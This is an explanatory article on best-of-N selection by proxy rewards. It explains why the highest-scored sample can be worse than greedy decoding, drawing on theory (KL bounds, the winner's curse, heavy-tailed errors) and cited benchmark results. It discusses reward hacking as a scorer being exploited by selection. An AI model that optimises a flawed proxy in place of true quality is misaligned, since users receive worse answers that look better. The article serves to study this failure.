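# Over-optimisation when choosing among samples: how the output a proxy reward selects can be worse than greedy decoding

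## What is choosing among samples by a proxy score?

A language model can produce many different answers to one prompt. In a procedure called best-of-N, developers let the model write N answers, have a program score each one, and return only the answer with the highest score. This requires no further training of the model, and it has raised accuracy on difficult benchmarks by several percentage points.

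The weak point is the score, which stands in for something nobody can measure when choosing, such as whether a proof is correct or whether a reader would find a summary useful. The score contains errors, so an answer may win because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. As N grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but past some point its actual quality may fall, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. In the worse cases, the winner is poorer than the single answer the same model gives by greedy decoding, which is the simplest way to get an answer from it and uses a fraction of the computation.

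### How a model produces an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A decoding rule then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write this for a prompt x and an answer y of H tokens as

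π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1}),

where π stands for the model's distribution over answers.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle the same prompt always leads to the same output. That output may not be the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. After A, the probability splits evenly among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, a single continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding chooses A first and therefore returns one of the 20% answers, even though the 36% answer is more probable.

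Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs give different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much they differ. It raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, while at T = 2 the first drops to 47%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100% and sampling becomes greedy decoding. *CoBa* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up, with 16 candidates per question at temperature 0.6 and a deterministic output as one of the baselines.

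One random sample (N = 1) and the greedy output are different, although both are "the model's answer without selection". Drawing more samples does not by itself bring them closer. If a program draws several independent candidates and picks one blindly, the result has the same distribution as a single draw. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses this fact to build a control condition for a robot. Whatever best-of-N gains or loses against one random sample therefore comes from the score.

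### Scores, and what they stand for

The score can come from several kinds of program. A reward model is usually a language model that its developers have retrained to output a number instead of text, often using people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A verifier estimates whether an answer is correct. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), the verifier is one small layer added to the model that wrote the answers, and it converts the model's internal state at the last token into a number between 0 and 1. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a language model reads the log of an attempt at a computer task, writes a brief analysis and assigns a score from 0 to 1. Developers can also score code by running tests, and score a robot's action by simulating it before the robot performs it.

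Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish the proxy reward from the true reward. The proxy reward is the computable score used to choose among samples. The true reward, or true quality, is what that score is meant to measure. Huang and colleagues' examples of true quality are agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker and passing a suite of unit tests. Because human judgement is expensive, some experiments use a stronger "gold" reward model instead.

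The same kind of software test can serve as a proxy, when it is used to choose an output, or as the measure of true quality, when it is used to judge the chosen output. A careful experiment keeps these uses separate. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, hidden tests determine whether a program patch is correct, and the selector never has access to their results.

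### Best-of-N, step by step

For a given prompt, best-of-N runs as follows.

1. Draw N answers independently from the model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer.
3. Find the answer with the highest proxy reward.
4. Return that answer and discard the others.

Take the question of how many prime numbers there are below 20. The right answer is 8. The scores in this example are invented.

| Sample | Answer | Proxy reward | Correct? |
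|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, with no working | 0.71 | Yes |
| 2 | 9, with a long and tidy list that includes 1 | 0.88 | No |
| 3 | 8, with a correct list | 0.80 | Yes |
| 4 | 7, because the list leaves out 2 | 0.35 | No |

Best-of-4 returns the second sample, which is wrong. The scorer is still somewhat useful, since it ranks both correct answers above the worse of the two errors and would have selected a correct answer if the second sample were absent. Picking one of the four at random would give a correct answer half the time. If greedy decoding gives the correct answer, 8, then best-of-4 does worse on this prompt despite generating four outputs instead of one.

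Someone who knew the truth would pick the first or third sample. This is oracle selection, the best that any choice among these four could achieve. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* applies it to eight patches per task and counts a task as solved if at least one patch passes the hidden tests, so the resulting figure measures how often the pool contains a correct patch. Oracle selection can't be used in practice because it requires the answers in advance.

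Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Best-of-N makes the proxy reward a target. A score may track quality well across a model's ordinary answers but mislead at the top of the ranking, where an answer is most likely to be chosen because the score greatly overrates it. Khalaf and colleagues define a "hacking threshold" beyond which true quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. For best-of-N, this threshold is a number of samples, the peak N. Goodhart's law does not determine where the peak lies. In Khalaf and colleagues' analysis, true quality may also improve at every N or decline from the first step of selection.

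### How far selection moves the output

Selection changes how often users receive each answer. The standard measure of this change is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the answers that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under best-of-N and its probability under the model alone. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural, and a value of zero means that nothing has changed. Developers generally want the KL divergence to stay small because they expect a system close to the original model to keep most of its abilities.

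For best-of-N there is a simple upper bound:

KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

The table gives the bound at three sample sizes. The third column converts it from nats to a ratio. If the divergence reaches the bound, a returned answer is typically that many times as probable under best-of-N as under the model alone.

| N | Upper bound (nats) | Typical ratio | Highest possible win rate on the proxy |
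|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 6 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 24 | 98.5% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 189 | 99.8% |

The distance grows slowly with N. Going from 16 samples to 512 takes 32 times as much sampling compute but adds only 3.4 nats, and at large N each doubling adds about 0.7 nats. Best-of-N also can't make any answer more than N times as probable as it was before selection, so it can only select answers the model already had some chance of writing.

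Many papers had treated the formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However large N becomes, selection can at most return the better output every time, which is a change of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when each answer is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat one, as with long free text, but it overstates the change when only a few answers are possible. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derived the same bound by a different method.

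The last column of the table comes from a second result by Beirami and colleagues. The win rate is the share of cases in which the selected answer outscores a fresh random sample, and it cannot exceed N/(N + 1). Ignoring ties, the fresh sample has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being the best of N + 1 independent draws, and whenever it is the best, the selected answer scores lower.

Neither result depends on true quality. A scorer that assigned a fixed but arbitrary number to every possible answer would shift the output distribution about as far as an excellent verifier would, and the answers it chose would win about as often on its own scale. The KL divergence therefore measures the strength of the selection. A high win rate on the proxy used for selection is nearly automatic, so it is no evidence that the answers have improved.

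### Three meanings of "worse than greedy"

The selected output can still be better than the greedy one after quality has fallen from its peak. Suppose true quality, on a scale of 0 to 100, averages 55 for one random sample, 60 for greedy decoding, 70 for best-of-8 and 64 for best-of-256. Best-of-256 shows over-optimisation because it is six points below the peak, but it is still better than both greedy decoding and a single random sample. A report of "degradation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

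"Worse than greedy decoding" can refer to the average score over all prompts, the share of prompts on which the selected answer loses, or the size of the loss on the few prompts where selection does the most harm. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose greedy decoding scores 60 on each of ten prompts. Best-of-4 scores 65 on seven of them and 55 on three. Best-of-64 scores 95 on four, 55 on five, and 5 on the last. Best-of-64 has the higher average (66 against 62), but it loses to greedy decoding on six prompts instead of three, and its largest loss is 55 points instead of 5.

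| | Greedy | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Prompts lost to greedy | n/a | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Largest loss on one prompt | n/a | 5 points | 55 points |

Best-of-64 is clearly better on average. On any single question, however, it has a six in ten chance of giving a poorer answer than greedy decoding, made up of a five in ten chance of a slightly poorer answer and a one in ten chance of one that is close to worthless. Which row matters depends on the use. A benchmark score is an average, but for medical advice or a robot near people, the bottom row may matter most.

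When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the change in the average equals the share of prompts where selection replaces a wrong answer with a right one, minus the share where it does the reverse. A gain of five points can therefore mean that 5% of prompts improved and none got worse, or that 15% improved and 10% got worse. This grading also hides the third meaning, because it counts harmless and disastrous mistakes equally as fails.

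Best-of-N returns different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a single run cannot show whether a bad result came from the selection rule or from an unlucky draw. To account for this, *Blind Spots* collects 32 attempts per task and averages the result of selection over every possible subset of a given size.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

Beirami and colleagues credit best-of-N to Stiennon and colleagues, who used it in 2020 for models that summarise text, and to Nakano and colleagues, who used it in 2021 for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) instead cites Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 used a learned scorer to choose among solutions to school mathematics problems.

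Developers' own documents mention the method mostly when reporting benchmark results. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model. The deployed model did not offer this. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes discarding patches that break the visible tests, then using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, called the presentation arguably misleading because users had no access to the version that produced the higher scores.

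Makers of coding agents do much the same. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that the success rate rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with the highest-scored of five. *SWE-Master* (2026) has a model predict each patch's test results three times and uses these simulated rewards to choose among the patches. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model that writes and verifies proofs, and *Reasoning Cache* (2026) adapts that paper's procedure into a loop that refines a pool of proofs and returns the one with the highest score.

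There is less evidence that products use this method. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model run with parallel test-time compute. That term can mean selecting by score, voting or merging several drafts.

The baselines in these documents seldom use greedy decoding. Anthropic's 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified is an average over ten trials without parallel sampling, and the single-attempt results in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report use default sampling settings. The original SWE-bench evaluation did use greedy decoding, with one patch per task, according to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026). So a reader can't tell from a published rise of seven points how the selected output compares with the greedy one, or how many tasks went from solved to failed under selection while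 the average rose.

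## How do random, badly scored and worst samples compare with greedy output?

Blind selection is no better than taking one random sample. When greedy output is better than a random sample, the scorer therefore has to improve on random choice by more than that gap for selection to beat greedy decoding. The gap is large for some models and tasks and close to zero for others. With some reasoning models, greedy decoding gives worse answers than a random sample.

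### One random sample against the greedy output

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy and sampled answers on seven benchmarks. Their main comparison covered GPT-4-Turbo and six open-weight models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. For each question they generated one greedy answer and between 16 and 128 samples, depending on the benchmark. They sampled at temperature 1 from the model's full distribution, so even very improbable tokens could appear. The table shows some of their results. The scores for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are win rates against another model's answers.

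| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Average sample | Greedy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.5 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 26.7 |
| HumanEval | GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 5.5 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | Qwen2-7B | 23.7 | 16.1 | 7.6 |
| MixEval (short answers) | Qwen2-7B | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
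| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | Llama-3-8B | 26.8 | 29.2 | −2.4 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than the average sample for all seven models on both GSM8K and HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so any single score is uncertain by several points, but Llama-3-8B's gap is far larger than that. On AlpacaEval, the average sample scored higher for six of the seven models, by at most 2.4 points, and greedy decoding scored higher for Mistral-7B.

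Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval differs because its requests are simpler and half of them ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard concerns coding and debugging. Their results on WildBench, a collection of real users' requests, fit this explanation. Llama-3-8B's greedy output scored 24.1 on coding and debugging, against 16.0 for sampled output, but the two were nearly equal on creative tasks, at 42.2 and 42.4. Sampling may hurt code more because one wrong line can break a program, while a story can be written well in many ways.

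When samples are this much less accurate than greedy output, selecting among a small number of them can't always match greedy decoding. If Llama-3-8B's samples are right 31.8% of the time on HumanEval, two independent samples include a right answer at most 1 − 0.682² = 53.5% of the time. Even oracle selection with N = 2 would therefore lose to greedy decoding, which scores 58.5%. A third sample raises the upper limit to 68.3%, but the actual rate is lower if problems differ in difficulty.

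Qwen2-7B on GSM8K is a milder case. When a scorer chooses between two samples, its choice affects the result only if one is right and the other wrong. To match greedy decoding, the scorer must pick the right sample in at least 79% of those mixed pairs, compared with 50% for random choice.

Temperature 1 is high for mathematics and code, and many users of best-of-N sample at lower temperatures. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7, restricted to the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. They tested four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with six samples per question. Greedy decoding beat the average sample in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost by 0.2 points in the last. Its largest lead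 was 2.8 points and its average lead was 1.2. Song and colleagues tested different models, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, but it suggests that at 0.7 a scorer needs to improve much less on the average sample to match greedy decoding.

Zhou and colleagues' data also show how often greedy decoding is right when every sample is wrong. On the mathematics benchmarks, all six samples were wrong for between 5.1% and 43.5% of the questions, and greedy decoding solved at most 6% of those. It was therefore right when every sample was wrong on less than 3% of each benchmark's questions. On every other question that greedy decoding solved, a perfect scorer could have matched it by choosing a correct sample.

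### How one token can spoil a sample

On one GSM8K question, Qwen2-7B's greedy output is right but most of its random samples are wrong. The question asks how many of ten karate classes, bought for $60, Manny can miss without the cost exceeding $10 per class attended. The answer is 4. Song and colleagues found that 89% of 128 samples at temperature 1 were wrong, with answers such as 1, 9 and 16. At that error rate, a pool of four samples contains at least one right answer 37% of the time, and a pool of 16 does so 84.5% of the time.

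The greedy output reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. It calculates a price of $6 per class, subtracts this from $10, and treats the remaining $4 as four classes. A benchmark that compares only final answers counts this as correct, but a verifier that evaluates the working might reasonably give it a low score.

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, offer a way to find the point at which a sample goes wrong. They call it sampling risk. For a partly written answer x, it is

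sampling risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)],

where R(x) is the reward if the model finishes the answer greedily from x, and v is a next token drawn at random. The second term is the expected reward if the model draws that single token and then goes back to greedy decoding. The reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A positive value means that sampling at this position does harm, and a negative value means that it helps.

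In one of their examples, the model is adding up the price of football equipment and has reached the cost of a pair of boots. The greedy token is 20, which leads to the correct total of 115. Drawing 30 instead leads to 105. If 20 had a probability of 70% (an invented figure) and every other token led to a wrong total, the sampling risk here would be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

A complete sample passes many such positions, so small risks add up. Suppose an answer has ten of them, each with a 5% chance of drawing a wrong token instead of the greedy one, and the model never recovers from a mistake. The sample is then right 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time, although the greedy output is always right. If each position offers just those two tokens, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the chance of drawing the wrong one from 5% to about 1.5%, and the sample is right 86% of the time.

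To see whether risky positions occur in practice, Troshin and colleagues examined 100 correct greedy solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to school mathematics problems, looking at positions where the model's most probable token was a whole number. Some positions were high-risk, and at these the model tended to spread its probability over several tokens. They then trained a small classifier to predict the risk, so that a model could decode greedily at risky positions and sample elsewhere. This made little difference at temperatures up to 0.5 and a larger difference above that.

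The case study included only problems that greedy decoding had solved, so R(x) was 1 at every position and the risk could never be negative. It therefore does not measure how often a randomly drawn token would have led to a correct answer where greedy decoding would have failed.

### Where greedy decoding is the weaker choice

Some reasoning models, which write a long stretch of working before they answer, score higher with random sampling than with greedy decoding. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 53.6% with sampling at temperature 0.6 and 38.7% with greedy decoding. On MATH-500 alone, it scored 83.1% with sampling and 67.2% with greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues report that greedy decoding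 scored 12 to 18 points lower than sampling for the versions they trained further, although the gap for one version in their table is only 10.5 points.

They attribute the gap to repetition. When the most probable next sentence is one the model has just written, greedy decoding has no randomness to break the cycle, so the model repeats the same lines until it reaches the length limit without giving an answer. About 22% of this model's greedy attempts at the training questions ended in a loop.

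The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Greedy outputs were limited to 12,288 tokens and samples to 32,768, so some greedy attempts may have reached the limit while still making progress. Looping also doesn't always make greedy decoding score lower than sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the other model in the study, looped in 21% of its greedy attempts. But before further training, and with equal length limits, it averaged 22.8% with greedy decoding and 19.9% with sampling. It may have looped mainly on questions it would have failed anyway.

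Results from a much larger model provide some independent support. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated 48 answers to each question in LiveMathBench, a collection of examination and competition problems. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.7% with greedy decoding. Their main table doesn't include the average sample's score, but two of its columns set a lower limit on it.

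The average accuracy of 16 samples equals the average of 16 shares: the share of questions with at least one right answer, with at least two, and so on up to 16. For this model, the shares for nine to 16 average 69.7%. The share for eight is 81.2%, and the shares for one to seven are at least as large. Average accuracy was therefore at least (81.2 + 69.7)/2, or about 75%, which is more than seven points above greedy decoding. The same calculation for the full DeepSeek-R1 gives a lower limit of 80.6%, just under its greedy score of 81.1%, so it doesn't show whether that model's average sample beat greedy decoding.

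Greedy decoding can also fail by making an agent too hesitant. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search a software repository and report which files a bug fix would need to change. On 450 bug reports not seen in training, the model found an average of 11.0% of the relevant files with greedy decoding and 30.6% with one sample at temperature 0.9. With an adjustment for greedy attempts lost to technical timeouts, sampling still did 2.65 times as well.

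| | Greedy | One sample |
|---|---|---|
| Handed in a report | 21.3% | 71.8% |
| Relevant files found, per report | 51.7% | 42.6% |
| Relevant files found, over all bugs | 11.0% | 30.6% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, so the entire loss under greedy decoding comes from bugs on which the agent never gave an answer. The reports it did produce under greedy decoding were better, perhaps because it finished mainly on the easier bugs. NS and colleagues use the single sample in their finished system. For a model like this one, the greedy output is easy to beat, and a guard that falls back on it would be using a weaker option than a single sample.

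### The lowest-scored candidate

Worst-of-N can mean returning the candidate with the lowest proxy reward. Experimenters can evaluate this candidate without drawing more samples, because they already have the scores, but published results that compare it with the greedy output, a random sample and the highest-scored candidate are hard to find. This comparison would help distinguish a scorer whose rankings are unrelated to quality from one whose rankings are informative overall but unreliable among the highest-scored candidates.

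If a scorer is uninformative, its highest- and lowest-ranked candidates are equally good on average, and no better or worse than a random sample. The simplest case is a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a language-model judge that gives all four candidates the same top score. Picking the highest score is then effectively a random choice, with an expected quality of about 0.74, and picking the lowest would give the same result. This also holds without ties if the scores depend on something unrelated to quality.

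An informative scorer tends to make the top-ranked sample more accurate than the bottom-ranked one. Accuracy averaged over all positions in the ranking must equal that of a random sample, because the positions together include every candidate exactly once. With two candidates, any gain at the top therefore means an equal loss at the bottom. With more than two, the top and bottom samples can both be less accurate than a random sample if those in the middle are more accurate. The table shows some possible patterns for N = 4, using invented accuracies. A random sample is right 70% of the time and the greedy output 74%.

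| Scorer | Highest-scored | Lowest-scored | Beats greedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 70% | 70% | No |
| Slightly informative | 73% | 66% | No |
| Detects bad answers but overrates some errors | 66% | 40% | No |
| Strongly informative | 85% | 45% | Yes |

The first three scorers all lose to greedy decoding, for different reasons. The second ranks candidates in roughly the right order but doesn't make up the four-point handicap. The third gives its lowest scores to poor candidates, which shows that it has learned a great deal about quality, but its highest-scored candidates are worse than a random sample. The example about prime numbers followed this pattern, with the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers both wrong and the two in between right. A developer who looked only at the highest-scored candidates could discard the third scorer as useless, when it might still filter out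 bad answers.

### The truly worst of N

More studies report on the candidate with the lowest true quality. Selecting it is the opposite of oracle selection and sets a floor on quality, because no scorer can pick a worse candidate from the same samples.

The floor is easy to confuse with the score of a benchmark's worst run, but it is much lower because it takes the worst sample separately for each question. Song and colleagues report a gap of 11.3 points between Qwen2-7B's best and worst runs on GSM8K. The runs averaged 72.0%, so the worst must have scored at least 60.7%. Each run takes one sample per question, so good and bad luck largely cancel out over the 1,319 questions.

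When answers are either right or wrong, the worst of N samples is right only if all N are right. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, writes the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed as θᵏ, where θ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If accuracy were 72% on every prompt, the probability that 16 samples were all right would be 0.72¹⁶, or 0.5%.

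Real prompts differ in difficulty, and this raises the figure. Each row of the next table has the same average accuracy of 72%.

| How the average arises | Worst of 16 is right | Best of 16 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 72% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Half at 94%, half at 50% | 18.6% | 100% |
| 60% of prompts at 100%, the rest at 30% | 60.0% | 99.9% |
| 72% of prompts at 100%, the rest at 0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

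In the second row, all 16 samples are right 37% of the time (0.94¹⁶) on the easier prompts and almost never on the harder ones, for an average of 18.6%. Making half the prompts harder barely lowers the average, because their chance of 16 right answers was only 0.5% to begin with, whereas making the other half easier raises their chance from 0.5% to 37%. The 16th power is a convex function, so spreading the accuracies out raises its average. In the last row, every sample for a given prompt has the same result, so selection can neither help nor hurt.

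Estimating this probability requires at least N samples, and preferably more. Suppose N is 16 and 40 of 48 samples are right. Liu and colleagues' method computes the fraction of all possible groups of 16 in which every answer is right, which is 2.8% here. Raising the accuracy of 40/48 to the 16th power would give 5.4%. On average, that shortcut overstates the probability, again because the function is convex.

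*Bank-World* (2026) shows how much differences in difficulty between tasks can affect the rate of repeated success. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus attempted each of the benchmark's 25 banking tasks eight times. It succeeded in two out of two attempts 32.7% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in eight out of eight only 1.1% of the time. It actually did so 24% of the time, because it succeeded every time on six tasks and never on eight others.

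The models also rank differently on their best and worst samples. Opus solved 68% of the tasks at least once, fewer than Gemini (76%) or Grok (80%). But it solved 24% in all eight attempts, compared with 0% for Gemini and 4% for Grok. Each task counts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the reversal is large. With a perfect scorer, Grok would have the highest accuracy of the three, while Opus would lose the least accuracy with a very bad one. Other coding agents show a similar spread in *SWE Atlas* (2026), where scores are two to three times as high for solving a task at least once in three attempts as for solving it all three times.

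Partial-credit grading also shows how bad the worst answer is. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 60 clinical cases and calculated the expected score of the worst of k answers. At k = 10, the specialised model MedGPT lost about a third of its score, while Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds. Claude-3.7 fell below 0.1, the lowest score of all the models.

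Liu and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, because they report the greedy output and the truly best and truly worst of 16 samples for the same questions. The table gives results for four of their models on two parts of LiveMathBench, which cover China's college entrance examination and the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for undergraduates.

| Model | Entrance exam: best | Greedy | Worst | Putnam: best | Greedy | Worst |
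|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.9% | 59.0% | 35.2% | 42.1% | 9.1% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.3% | 72.7% | 56.9% | 50.4% | 18.2% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.6% | 68.2% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 18.2% | 6.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 92.3% | 86.4% | 55.0% | 88.4% | 27.3% | 11.7% |

The accuracy of any scorer choosing among 16 samples must fall between the best and worst columns. On the entrance examination, a perfect scorer could add 5.9 points to QwQ's greedy score, while the worst possible scorer could subtract 31.4. QwQ has the highest greedy score of the four models but a lower worst-case score than Qwen2.5-72B, so greedy accuracy is a poor guide to how much accuracy bad selection could lose. On the Putnam problems, QwQ could gain 61.1 points but lose only 15.6. The Putnam set is probably very small, since all the greedy scores are multiples of one eleventh, but the contrast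 is large enough that different results on a few questions would not reverse it. Selection can help most when greedy decoding usually fails but the model sometimes finds the answer.

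## Why can the highest-scored sample be a bad one?

The highest score in a pool of samples tends to be too high, because a sample is more likely to come first if the proxy reward overrates it. Economists call this the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the right to drill in an oil field, the highest bid often comes from the company that most overestimated the amount of oil, even if the companies' estimates are right on average.

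The proxy reward of an output is U = V + X, where V is the output's true quality and X is the scorer's error. Best-of-N picks the output with the highest U from N samples. That output tends to have a high X, an effect called the winner's curse, but a high X alone does no harm because V can be high too. Whether V rises or falls as N grows depends on how large the biggest errors are and which outputs they affect.

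### Moderate errors unrelated to quality

In the mildest case, quality and error both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and the error averages zero and is independent of quality. If the two also have equal spreads, half of the winner's lead over the average score comes from quality and half from error, on average. A winner that scores two points above average is then expected to be one point better than average and overrated by one point.

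In general, the winner's expected gain in true quality over a random sample is

gain = m_N × σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²),

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of quality and error, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16). The table gives the result for equal spreads, in standard deviations of true quality.

| N | Winner's proxy reward above average | Winner's true quality above average |
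|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The winner's lead in score is twice its lead in quality at every N, but a larger N always gives a better output on average. Noisier scores slow this improvement without reversing it. If the errors have three times the spread of quality, the winner's lead in quality is only a tenth of its lead in score, and the gain at N = 16 falls from 1.25 to 0.56.

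Over-optimisation is impossible here, but the highest-scored sample can still be worse than the greedy output. Suppose the greedy output is half a standard deviation better than a random sample. If the proxy's errors have the same spread as the samples' true quality, best-of-N overtakes greedy decoding at N = 3. If the errors are three times as large, it needs 11 samples, and if they are ten times as large, it needs about two million. A developer who finds that best-of-8 loses to greedy decoding therefore can't tell from this result alone whether N is too large or too small.

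### Rare, enormous errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, but not under every distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this difference can determine whether selection works at all. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Insurance claims and city sizes are familiar examples. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large.

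Suppose one output has a true quality of 0 and another has a true quality of 1. The worse output scores above a threshold t only if the error in its score exceeds t, while the better output needs an error above only t − 1. Selection works to the extent that an error above t − 1 is more likely than an error above t.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the better output scores above 5 about 110 times as often as the worse one, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, with the probability of an error above x proportional to 1/x², the better output scores above 5 only 56% more often, and above 100 only 2% more often. Outputs score that high because of a huge error, and a one-point difference in quality hardly affects the odds.

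Kwa and colleagues proved that in the limit the advantage disappears completely. Their theorem requires that

- quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average;
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed;
- high quality is much rarer than large error. Formally, for some power p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

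The average quality of outputs scoring above t then approaches the average quality of all outputs. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an online appendix that proves a version of this result, explains it in terms of selection pressure. If increasing error takes relatively little pressure while increasing quality takes more and more, very strong selection yields only error.

The theorem concerns outputs that score above a threshold, but it also applies to best-of-N if we take the second-highest score in the pool as the threshold. The winner is then a random sample, conditioned on scoring above that threshold. As N grows, the second-highest score rises past any fixed level, so the winner's expected quality falls back to that of a random sample.

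Conversely, Kwa and colleagues also proved that selection can raise average quality as far as one likes if quality has no upper limit, quality is independent of the error, and the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t as t grows. Errors that follow a bell curve meet the last condition. If answers are only right or wrong, the same reasoning implies that selection can bring accuracy as close to 100% as one likes.

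An exponential tail gives a result between these two. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one is worth zero, and the error has an exponential tail with a scale of one point. A right answer is then 2.72 times as likely as a wrong one to score above any high threshold. If 72% of random samples are right, accuracy levels off at 87.5% as N grows.

#### A simplified example

Consider again Song and colleagues' figures for Qwen2-7B on GSM8K, where an average sample is right 72.0% of the time and greedy decoding 83.5%. Suppose a scorer works well on most of this model's samples, so that its choice from a pool of four or more is right 90% of the time. However, it overrates 1% of samples so much that they outscore all the others. This error is equally likely for right and wrong answers.

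A pool of N samples avoids all such mistakes with probability 0.99ᴺ. If it contains one, the winner is effectively a random sample and is right 72% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore

0.9 × 0.99ᴺ + 0.72 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ).

This gives an accuracy of 89.3% at N = 4 and 81.5% at N = 64. Accuracy drops below that of greedy decoding at N = 45, then keeps falling towards a limit of 72%. The highest-scored sample becomes worse than greedy decoding only because a random sample was already worse. If a reasoning model's random samples beat its greedy output, errors of this kind could never make the highest-scored sample worse than greedy decoding, provided the scorer is otherwise useful.

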